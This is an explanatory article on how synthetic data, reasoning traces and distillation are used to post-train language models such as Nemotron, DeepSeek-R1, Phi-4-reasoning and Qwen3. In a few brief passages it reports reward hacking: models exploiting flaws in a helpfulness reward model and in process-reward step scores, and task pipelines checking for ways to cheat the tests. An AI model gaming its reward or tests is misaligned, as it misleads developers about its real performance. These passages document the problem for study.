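| Stage | Examples | HumanEval (code) | GSM8K (mathematics) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on code | 800,000 | 70.7 | 77.6 | 46.4 |
| General SFT | 200,000 | 66.5 | 87.9 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 160,000 | 67.1 | 88.5 | 61.7 |
| Reward-aware preference tuning, three rounds | 300,000 | 73.2 | 92.3 | 79.9 |

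The sets total 1.46 million examples. NVIDIA used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, or 1.4% of that total, so the 98% seems to be a share of examples rather than tokens. The figure is also somewhat imprecise because NVIDIA added existing datasets, including human-annotated questions about documents, without explaining how it classified them. Some examples with model-written answers use prompts from real users' conversations with chatbots.

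NVIDIA used half of the human-annotated examples for SFT and the other 10,000, a set called HelpSteer2, to train its reward model. The reward model scores an answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA used it to filter synthetic dialogues and to rank most of the preference pairs, so human judgement helped select a large part of the synthetic 98% of the data.

In earlier rounds, a general language model, rather than the reward model, compared the answers. On pairs that are hard to tell apart, it chose correctly 54% of the time, close to chance, while the reward model reached 87%. To reduce these errors, NVIDIA showed the language model each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs for which it chose the same answer both times.

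The reward model also supplied a measure of how much better one answer was. DPO doesn't use this measure and keeps pushing the scores of the two answers apart, even if the worse one is nearly as good. NVIDIA's reward-aware method trains the gap in DPO scores to match the gap in rewards. With a reward gap of 0.2, the target for σ in the DPO formula is 0.55, and with a gap of 3 it is 0.95. The smaller target lets training stop separating two nearly equal answers early.

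NVIDIA also noticed that DPO often lowered the probability of the better answer along with that of the worse one, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. NVIDIA and Meta both added a term to the loss that trains the model to imitate the better answer. Their preference tuning therefore also taught the model to reproduce text that a generator had written.

#### Which model wrote each round

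NVIDIA ran post-training in parallel with pretraining, so each round could start from a better base model:

| Round | Generator | Model trained on its output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | An intermediate checkpoint of Nemotron-4 340B |
| 2 | The chat model produced in round 1 | A later checkpoint of Nemotron-4 340B |

NVIDIA first used an outside model from Mistral as the generator, choosing it for its ability and permissive licence. This model also wrote many of the synthetic prompts. From the second round on, the main generator was an earlier version of the model NVIDIA was developing. To make the preference pairs more varied, NVIDIA sampled answers from several intermediate models. It also built harder pairs from several answers by its best model.

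The first chat model outperformed Mixtral, which NVIDIA takes as evidence that a student model isn't limited by its teacher's ability. The claim holds here, but the Nemotron checkpoint already beat Mixtral's base model before training on any of this data. Mixtral's answers may mainly have taught it how to behave in a conversation, which a stronger base model could then do better. NVIDIA credits the progress between rounds to improvements in both the base model and the data.

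### Writing the task and writing the answer

Different models can write the prompts and the answers, which affect the successor differently. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually leaves the prompt out of the loss, so the successor learns to produce the words in the answers, while the prompts determine which situations it is trained on.

| | A person wrote the answer | A model wrote the answer |
|---|---|---|
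| A person wrote the task | Traditional annotation | Rejection sampling on annotators' prompts for Llama 3 |
| A model wrote the task | Instruction backtranslation | Self-Instruct |

Instruction backtranslation was introduced in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Like instruction reversal for Phi-4, it starts from existing text. A model writes instructions to match human-written web pages, then helps pick the best pairs of instruction and text. A dataset made this way would count as partly synthetic, although a model trained on it learns to write only the human text. The early chat model Alpaca instead learned from answers written by a model. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) reports that Alpaca used Self-Instruct to generate its queries and took its answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

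Model-written tasks tend to be easier than real ones. For Nemotron-4, NVIDIA had Mixtral answer both synthetic prompts and real prompts from chatbot users. A reward model rated the answers to the synthetic prompts as more helpful on average, and NVIDIA concluded that the real prompts were harder. It used both in training.

GPT-4o wrote prompts to fill gaps in the Tulu 3 dataset, and Qwen2.5 72B produced parts of SmolTalk. Djuhera and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B rated more than 80% of the prompts in the two datasets as good or excellent. In single exchanges, better prompts generally came with better answers. The link was weaker in longer conversations, often because a later turn cleared up an ambiguous request.

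#### Nemotron 3 Super

By 2026, NVIDIA had divided the work among many more models. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes an SFT set of over 7 million samples, a large share of them for *agentic* tasks, in which the model takes a series of actions such as searching the web or editing files.

| Data | Source of the task | Writer of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | GitHub issues, some restated by Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-Coder |
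| Web search | A model, using linked facts from the Wikidata database | MiniMax-M2 |
| Use of a computer terminal | Mostly synthetic tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Financial questions | 565 expert questions, expanded with templates and reworded by gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b |

The search data is built from difficult questions with known answers. A program follows four to eight links between facts in Wikidata and records the last item as the answer. A model turns the chain into a question, then rewrites the question to hide the intermediate steps. MiniMax-M2 has to search for the answer, which takes an average of 12 tool calls. The successor imitates MiniMax-M2's search steps and reasoning.

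The answers to the financial questions came from rejection sampling with two outside models. For each question, gpt-oss-120b wrote five answers and Qwen3-235B chose the best, which produced about 366,000 examples.

In some datasets, models simulate every participant. For customer-service conversations, models invented the company's policies, tools and customers, then played out 16 conversations for each scenario. Another model judged the conversations, and NVIDIA dropped scenarios where all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed. This yielded 279,116 conversations in 838 domains, compared with 15,588 in five domains for the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano. A separate set of 1.5 million examples used DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. A model also generated the tools' responses, so the successor could learn from results that no real tool would return.

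Nearly all the models that NVIDIA names as sources of the SFT data for Nemotron 3 Super come from other developers. In 2024, NVIDIA had used Mixtral mainly to get started and then switched to its own checkpoints. For Nemotron 3 Super, it used answers from its own model in a short final SFT stage, which teaches the model to work within a reasoning budget, and throughout reinforcement learning. NVIDIA doesn't explain the change, but it may have been made because strong open-weight models had become available.

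### Synthesised tasks and environments in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes its own answers, so who or what writes the tasks matters more. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a post-training process of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. DeepSeek put its effort into generating tasks and introduced no new training algorithm. It credits improvements in synthesised data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains".

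DeepSeek defines a task as three parts: a problem, an environment, and a system that verifies the result. A coding task might consist of a request for a new feature, a copy of the software with everything needed to run it, and a set of tests. A flaw in any part can spoil the task. For example, if the tests check for something that isn't in the request, training penalises correct solutions.

For coding, DeepSeek starts from public GitHub repositories and from difficult sessions that employees and partners had with coding agents. Several agents, each a language model with its own job, then build the task:

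1. The first checks that the software can run and that a program can verify the work. It chooses a starting point and designs the task, including some tests that should fail before the work is done and pass afterwards, and others that should pass throughout.
2. Another sets up the software and the tests, and removes any traces that would give away the solution.
3. Several others attempt the task.
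4. An inspector reviews the task and the attempts for errors, mismatches between the tests and the description, and ways to cheat.
5. If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it and the task goes back for checking.

To train its model for general office work, DeepSeek builds imitations of business software that respond as the real tools do. It also turns failures that employees report into new practice tasks, so real use helps determine what the model practises even when models build the tasks.

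DeepSeek also trains its model to create better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness. Both rewards are needed because a model rewarded only for difficulty could write impossible tasks, and one rewarded only for correctness could write trivial ones. Inspection of the tasks continues after training starts, because new attempts at them can reveal flaws that the first reviewers missed.

It is plausible that the data produced nearly all the gains, but the evidence doesn't isolate their effect well. DeepSeek kept its established training methods, so a better algorithm can't explain the improvement. However, it also used a new base model and more reinforcement learning. Its published curves show scores rising with more training steps, but they don't compare older and newer tasks over the same number of steps. That comparison would separate the effect of task quality from the effect of more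 training.

DeepSeek doesn't identify the model behind each agent, so some tasks could come from a finished predecessor and others from a checkpoint. Either way, the model that writes the tasks writes almost none of the text that reinforcement learning reinforces. It still strongly influences the successor, because its tests determine which of the successor's own attempts earn a reward.

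## Reasoning traces as training data

A textbook solution usually shows only the steps that worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a report on a reasoning model, argues that human answers are not always the best training material, because people often leave out how they checked and reconsidered their work. A model that solves problems at length writes out these steps, including its failed attempts. A developer can keep the traces that end in a correct answer and fine-tune another model on them.

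Training examples that contain reasoning traces are long. The general English answers in Llama 3's SFT data averaged 317 tokens, while DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaged about 6,100, most of them intermediate reasoning. A generator that writes traces therefore produces far more of the tokens its successor is trained to predict than one that writes short answers.

### How DeepSeek built R1

R1 starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671B parameters. DeepSeek had already turned the same base into an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3. While developing R1, DeepSeek also trained a separate model, R1-Zero, and three intermediate versions, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The scores are for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

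| Model | Starting point | Training | Who wrote the training text | AIME | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Reinforcement learning | R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on thousands of examples | R1-Zero, edited by DeepSeek-V3 and people | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning | The model in training | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 examples | Dev2 for the reasoning; DeepSeek-V3 and its SFT data for most of the rest | 78.1 | 78.1 |
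| R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning | The model in training | 79.8 | 83.3 |

#### R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, without giving it any worked examples to imitate. At each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program rewarded an attempt for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), then compared each attempt with the others on the same question:

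advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. When the reward depends only on correctness and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

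Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its attempts grew much longer. Words that signal reconsideration, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent.

R1-Zero had no traces to imitate in post-training, but V3-Base's pretraining data probably contained some. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic text to that data, but that some web pages contained many answers by OpenAI models. DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Long reasoning can therefore develop without traces from a reasoning model, although Qwen's pretraining data could also have included ordinary chatbot answers.

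#### The cold-start examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore prepared a small set of more readable traces, which it calls cold-start data:

1. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of thousands of prompts.
2. DeepSeek kept those with a correct answer and a readable format.
3. Human annotators reworded some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style.
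4. A language model rewrote more traces, using the human versions as examples, and people checked the results.
5. DeepSeek-V3 tidied the reasoning, translated it into the language of the question and wrote a readable solution to go with it.

This resembles rephrasing web pages, except that the source text is R1-Zero's traces rather than human writing. R1-Zero supplied the method of solving each problem, while DeepSeek-V3 and the annotators supplied much of the wording. R1 tends to use "I" in its reasoning, where R1-Zero used "we" or no pronoun, because DeepSeek thought users would find "I" more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this style may make users trust the model more than they should.

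Dev1, the model fine-tuned on these examples, followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but did worse at mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small dataset. R1's first reinforcement learning run then produced Dev2, which regained most of the lost mathematics performance. The run used an extra reward, equal to the share of words in the intended language, to stop the model from mixing languages. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding scores.

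#### The 800,000 examples

DeepSeek next had Dev2 answer a large set of reasoning prompts several times each and kept only the correct answers, about 600,000 examples. About 200,000 more examples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek reused some of these from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. For some tasks, it had DeepSeek-V3 write reasoning, which people checked.

Multiplying the number of examples by their average length shows how much text each domain contributed:

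| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Total tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 2.41B | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 1.57B | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 0.05B | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 0.03B | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 0.25B | 6% |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 | 4.31B | 100% |

The general examples make up 22% of the set but only 6% of its tokens. The whole set has about 0.03% as many tokens as the 14.8T used in pretraining, or less than 0.1% counting the two or three passes that DeepSeek made over it.

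DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on this data instead of continuing to train Dev2. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of R1's reasoning, also notes this restart. The resulting model, Dev3, therefore learned from Dev2 only through text. It still scored about as well as Dev2 or better on most mathematics and coding tests, so a few billion tokens were enough to pass on nearly all the measured benefit of the earlier reinforcement learning. Dev3's four-point lead on AIME may come from training only on Dev2's correct answers, but the lead amounts to about one of the test's 30 questions.

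#### The final training

The last stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, starting from Dev3. Programs checked the answers to reasoning tasks, and reward models scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek-V3 had supplied the preferences for the helpfulness model by comparing 66,000 pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the answers in random order.

DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the final 400 steps. When it trained for longer with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, which suggests the model being trained was exploiting flaws in the reward. The final stage improved mathematics only slightly, but R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of conversational answers, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%.

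### Qwen and Llama models trained on the same text

DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples again to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. It applied no reinforcement learning to them.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
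| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

MATH-500 contains 500 questions from the MATH benchmark, and LiveCodeBench consists of competitive programming problems. The smallest model easily beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but did much worse on GPQA's science questions and on programming. The traces apparently taught a 1.5B model to work through competition problems without giving it the knowledge of a much larger model. The 1.5B and 7B versions also had an advantage in mathematics because they started from Qwen models specialised in the subject.

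The name "R1-Distill" is slightly misleading. *DeepSeek-R1* says in one place that the smaller models' training examples were generated with R1, but its fuller account of the dataset attributes them to DeepSeek-V3 and the checkpoint from the first reinforcement learning run (Dev2). The finished R1 was trained on the same examples as the smaller models, but only R1 then had the final reinforcement learning.

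R1's reasoning examples came from one of its own checkpoints, and most of its other training examples came from its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3. The Qwen and Llama models were trained on the same text, which in their case came from an outside model.

### Imitation against reinforcement learning on a 32B model

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level without another model's traces. It ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, the same base it used for the 32B distilled model. The resulting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, wrote over 5 million attempts of its own.

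| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote over 64 attempts | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Imitating traces clearly worked better here. The distilled model scored higher with one attempt per AIME problem than the other model did by voting over 64 attempts, so its advantage was not only greater consistency on problems both models could already solve.

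The traces came from a model that had learned to write them through reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show that imitation can replace reinforcement learning. DeepSeek spent 101,000 GPU hours on R1-Zero and 41,000 on R1, compared with 5,000 on creating the SFT data. Distillation takes little compute for a developer that can use someone else's traces, but only because the teacher has already been trained.

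The comparison also covers only one model size and one training recipe, and the distilled model was trained on a wider range of tasks. The comparison is fairly good evidence about how to train a 32B model when a much stronger teacher is available, but weak evidence about how to train the strongest model, which has no such teacher.

DeepSeek didn't test the two methods together on the 32B model, but Microsoft did with the 14B Phi-4. After fine-tuning Phi-4 on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, Microsoft ran 90 steps of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems. According to *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, this run raised performance on AIME by more than 10%. The gain may be slightly overstated, because Microsoft chose the checkpoint with the best score on AIME 2024. It still suggests that a model can improve through its own attempts after learning from a teacher model.

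### R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as each other's generators

Before DeepSeek-V3 helped to write R1's training data, an R1 model had helped to write DeepSeek-V3's. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek used "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" to generate answers in mathematics, programming and logic. The answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek didn't simply fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 on them.

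To produce fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek first trained a separate expert model for each domain. The expert's supervised fine-tuning data paired each problem with two answers, an ordinary one and one from R1 that came with a system prompt asking for reflection and checking. During reinforcement learning, the expert learned to combine the two styles even without that prompt. DeepSeek then sampled answers from the experts and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on the good ones, so DeepSeek-V3 learned R1's methods mostly from text that other models had written.

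DeepSeek measured the effect on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, by comparing fine-tuning on short reasoning with fine-tuning on the experts' answers:

| Test | Score before | Score after | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 31.1 | 37.4 | 718 | 783 |
| MATH-500 | 74.6 | 83.2 | 769 | 1,510 |

Training on the experts' reasoning improved the student's mathematics but made its answers almost twice as long, even though that reasoning had been shortened. DeepSeek says it chose the settings for DeepSeek-V3 to balance accuracy against length.

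Two models can each generate data for the other because "R1" refers to a series of versions, not a single model. The order was roughly this:

1. An early R1 model wrote reasoning for the domain experts.
2. The experts wrote reasoning answers for DeepSeek-V3.
3. The finished DeepSeek-V3 edited R1-Zero's traces, judged some of Dev2's answers and wrote part of the 200,000 other examples.
4. DeepSeek trained the released R1 with that data.

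DeepSeek doesn't say which base model the early R1 model was built on or how it was trained, so it is unclear whether it was an early R1-Zero or something else. This makes it hard to count how many generations of models contributed to R1.

An even older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, probably also wrote some of R1's examples. It wrote the answers for DeepSeek-V3's non-reasoning data, such as creative writing and role-play, and people checked them. DeepSeek then reused parts of this data for R1. The reused answers make up at most a small part of the set, because all the general examples together account for 6% of its tokens.

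### Traces in Phi-4-reasoning and Nemotron Nano 2

Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini to generate all the answers in the supervised fine-tuning set of reasoning examples for Phi-4-reasoning. The set has more than 1.4 million examples, totaling 8.3B tokens. Microsoft trained on about 16B tokens, or roughly two passes through the set. The examples average about 5,900 tokens, close to the average in DeepSeek's set.

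NVIDIA used reasoning traces from several developers' models, both during and after pretraining. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes using DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-235B, to expand a set of 88,600 science and mathematics questions and write the solutions. The Qwen3 models ran in reasoning mode.

DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller Qwen3 model generated new questions based on law school admission tests and other exams. DeepSeek-V3 generated reasoning for all of them, and NVIDIA kept the answers that won a majority vote. This produced another 8.2B tokens, a small addition to 20 trillion tokens of pretraining, but Nemotron Nano 2 had therefore already been trained on long reasoning before post-training began.

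NVIDIA used about 90B tokens for post-training, most of them in examples with reasoning traces. It deliberately cut the reasoning short in about 5% of the data so that the model could learn to answer within a limited budget, when it has to stop reasoning early.

### What makes a trace useful

A generator's strength seems to matter more for reasoning traces than for rephrased web pages, probably because a web page already contains the facts, while a teacher has to find the solution itself. When Microsoft compared teachers, o3-mini at medium effort produced about the same results as DeepSeek-R1 with fewer tokens. At high effort, o3-mini was a consistently better teacher, although its students also wrote longer answers.

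Microsoft looked for training problems at the edge of Phi-4's ability. When it had no answer key, it used a strong model's most common answer instead and measured how often the answers of a weaker model, such as Phi-4 itself, matched it. If they matched almost every time, Phi-4 had little to learn from the problem.

Problems with short, definite answers were particularly helpful. Microsoft had some mathematics problems, including geometry, rewritten to ask for a number instead of a proof. Adding such problems to the training data improved results on the 2022 to 2024 AIME exams by 3% to 10%. The new questions may have taught better reasoning, but they also matched AIME's format, in which every answer is a whole number.

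Phi-4-reasoning started using the tags around its reasoning very early in training, but its accuracy kept rising long afterwards. This is reasonable evidence that it learned more than formatting from the traces. It also learned some things that Microsoft may not have wanted. For safety questions, Microsoft gave o3-mini detailed guidelines, then removed them from the prompts used to train Phi-4-reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning learned to write variations of the missing guidelines in its reasoning.

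*Motif 3* (2026) describes how Motif Technologies fine-tuned a preliminary model, identified where it failed and generated training examples for those failures. For tasks that take many actions, the examples focused on individual decisions the model was likely to get wrong. Motif then returned to the pretrained checkpoint and fine-tuned it on these examples, complete records of successful work and other data.

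Targeting a model's mistakes could make better use of a long trace, since the model may already handle most of the steps well. But including the method in a finished model's training doesn't show how much it helped. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same amount of training on untargeted traces. The targeted examples may also be less useful for other models, because each model makes different mistakes.

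### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Most checks on traces test the result. For mathematics, DeepSeek requires the answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. The program can recognise equivalent expressions, so it can accept x + x when the reference answer is 2x. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning data because they are difficult to check this way. For some questions that fixed rules couldn't grade, DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with the reference answer.

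For programming, DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems whose official tests were not public. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote programs to generate new tests. DeepSeek then used correct human submissions to remove invalid tests, and incorrect human submissions to find tests that exposed errors. This check is stronger than having a model test its own program with its own tests, because both kinds of submission provide outside evidence. A program can still pass every test but fail on an input the tests don't cover.

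Other filters select for readability. DeepSeek removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. This makes the later model's reasoning easier to read, but a readable trace can still be wrong.

None of these checks establishes that the reasoning supports the answer. A model can guess, make two mistakes that cancel out, or recognise a problem and remember its solution. Guessing is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose a model reasons correctly on some attempts and guesses at random on the rest. Among the traces with a correct answer, the share that are guesses would be:

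| Attempts with sound reasoning | Four answer options | 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 69% | 0.9% |

The problem is therefore worst for hard multiple-choice questions. More attempts make it more likely that a bad trace passes the filter. If a model guesses among four options 16 times, there is a 99% chance that at least one guess is correct. DeepSeek's science questions for reinforcement learning were multiple choice, but science makes up only about 1% of the examples in its large SFT set. Random guesses are probably a small problem in the mathematics data, though the calculation doesn't cover other ways that faulty reasoning can reach a correct answer.

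One of DeepSeek's examples shows a milder version. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of several square roots, which equals the length of a path made of straight segments. The trace includes the observation that the shortest path would be a single straight line, which would prove the result, but drops it because the number of segments is fixed. That is not an obstacle, since a straight line can be divided into any number of segments. The trace then uses calculus to find a candidate for the minimum but never shows that it is the minimum. The answer, 12, is correct, so answer matching accepts the whole trace.

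SFT trains the student to predict every token of an accepted trace, including any bad arguments that don't contribute to the answer. GRPO has the same weakness because it assigns the same advantage to every token in an attempt. If an attempt contains a mistake but still ends with the right answer, training makes the mistake more likely along with the correct steps.

DeepSeek tried to address this with a *process reward model*, which scores each step of the reasoning. It found that steps are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling is hard to scale. Models also learned to exploit the step scores during reinforcement learning. The method was useful for ranking finished answers, but DeepSeek decided the benefit didn't justify the extra computation and trained R1 without it.

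## Teachers that score the student's text instead of writing it

DeepSeek gave up scoring R1's reasoning step by step, partly because steps are hard to define. A teacher model's probabilities give finer feedback, token by token, and no one has to define a step. Distillation can move the student's probabilities towards the teacher's on any text, whether a person, the student or the teacher wrote it.

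This feedback measures agreement with the teacher, not correctness. If the teacher is confident and wrong, the student learns the error.

### Comparing two sets of probabilities

Suppose a text reads "(x − 2)(x − 5) = 0, so x = 2" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. "Or" and "and" are both sensible continuations, but "minus" isn't. The probabilities here are invented:

| Next token | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
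|---|---|---|---|
| or | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| and | 49% | 40% | 9% |
| minus | 1% | 20% | 1% |

If the teacher wrote the next token, the student would get a single word, perhaps "or", and training would make only that word more likely. The student would need many such examples to learn that "and" is about as good. The teacher's probabilities provide this information at once, and also show that "minus" is almost always wrong.

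The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. It has two versions. With q for the teacher's probability, p for the student's, and a sum over every token v,

forward KL = Σ q(v) log(q(v) ÷ p(v)),

reverse KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v) ÷ q(v)).

For Student A, the forward KL is

0.5 log(0.5 ÷ 0.4) + 0.49 log(0.49 ÷ 0.4) + 0.01 log(0.01 ÷ 0.2) = 0.11 + 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.18,

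and the reverse KL is

0.4 log(0.4 ÷ 0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4 ÷ 0.49) + 0.2 log(0.2 ÷ 0.01) = −0.09 − 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.43.

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Student B | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Forward KL ranks Student A higher because it gives the most weight to tokens that are likely under the teacher, and Student B gives too little probability to "and". Reverse KL ranks Student B higher because it gives the most weight to tokens that are likely under the student, and Student A writes "minus" a fifth of the time. Forward KL therefore trains a student to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL trains it to avoid what the teacher wouldn't write, even if its output becomes less varied. The choice matters most when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly.

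Developers also have to choose whether the teacher or the student writes the text on which they compare the two models. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that this decision is separate from the choice between forward and reverse KL, although people often pair the teacher's text with forward KL and the student's text with reverse KL. The pairing has a mathematical basis. Adding up the forward KL over every position in the teacher's texts gives, on average, the forward KL between the two models' probabilities for whole texts, and the same is true of reverse KL and the student's texts. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes experiments with all four combinations.

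### A larger model's probabilities in pretraining

Distillation can replace ordinary next-token prediction in pretraining. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, describes training the smaller ones on a larger model's probabilities. The loss is −Σ q(v) log p(v), where q is the teacher's distribution and p is the student's. It differs from the forward KL by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so lowering one lowers the other equally.

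With this loss, the word that actually comes next on a page doesn't directly affect the target at that position and only becomes context for later ones. The teacher determines what the student learns to predict from the page, even if a person wrote all of it. In describing the method, Google calls the teacher only "a large model", without specifying whether it belonged to the same generation as the students.

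Storing all of the teacher's probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would take 256,000 terabytes, compared with about 4 for the text itself, assuming a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability. *Let the Data Decide* (2026), which studies distillation in continued pretraining, describes keeping only the teacher's *k* most likely tokens at each position and rescaling their probabilities. With *k* = 2 in the example above, "minus" would disappear, and "or" and "and" would get 50.5% and 49.5%. The student's probabilities don't need storing because training uses them as soon as it computes them.

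### How on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation has five steps:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer. At each position it calculates its own probabilities for the next token, given the prompt and everything the student has written so far.
3. A program compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's, usually by reverse KL.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the difference.
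5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The comparison can cover the whole vocabulary or only the tokens with the highest probability under the student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the second option as the usual practice. The version that requires the least computation scores only the token the student wrote, as log q − log p. If Student A writes "or", the score is +0.22 and training makes that token slightly more likely, whereas "minus" scores −3.0 and becomes much less likely.

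The method addresses a weakness of training on a teacher's text. A student trained only on the teacher's finished answers learns to continue what the teacher wrote. When it later writes its own answer, it may make a mistake the teacher would never make, and its training contains no example of how to continue from there. The longer the answer, the more likely such a mistake becomes. If the chance of one is 2% at each of 100 steps, only 13% of the student's answers will avoid them. Some of the student's training also goes into continuing passages it would never write itself.

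On-policy distillation trains the student only on text the student writes. After a mistake in that text, the teacher might assign a high probability to "wait" or a correction, so the student can learn to recover. The feedback is also more detailed than in GRPO, which gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

### Qwen3's smaller models

Alibaba used both kinds of distillation for Qwen3. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest models went through four stages of post-training, including two rounds of reinforcement learning. Six smaller models, with 0.6B to 30B parameters, learned from the large ones instead. They first imitated text that teachers had written, with and without long reasoning. They then wrote their own answers, and training moved their probabilities towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B.

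In early experiments, this took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage process and gave better results. The distilled models were more often right on the first attempt. They also solved more problems when they had 64 attempts, which suggests that distillation did more than make them consistent on problems they could already solve. The comparison excludes the compute used to train the teachers, but Alibaba had to train them only once for all six students.

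The Qwen3 teachers and students belong to the same generation, but Alibaba had prepared the large teacher models for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning them on selected reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, its previous reasoning model. Some of what QwQ-32B had learned could therefore reach the smallest Qwen3 models through their teachers' probabilities.

### DeepSeek-V4's specialists

The experts for DeepSeek-V3 wrote answers, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the final model on the good ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialists that score the student's answers instead. DeepSeek fine-tuned its pretrained model separately for areas such as mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and following instructions, then improved each version by reinforcement learning. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning. More than ten of these models then taught a single student, with the loss

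loss = Σ wᵢ × reverse KL between the student and specialist i.

The weight wᵢ reflects the importance of specialist i. The student learns mainly from the specialist relevant to the task, such as the mathematics specialist for a mathematics problem.

Distillation replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. DeepSeek argues that it avoids the performance loss that often occurs when a developer trains one model on everything at once or averages the parameters of several specialist models. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's main results compare finished models, so they don't show how much distillation contributed.

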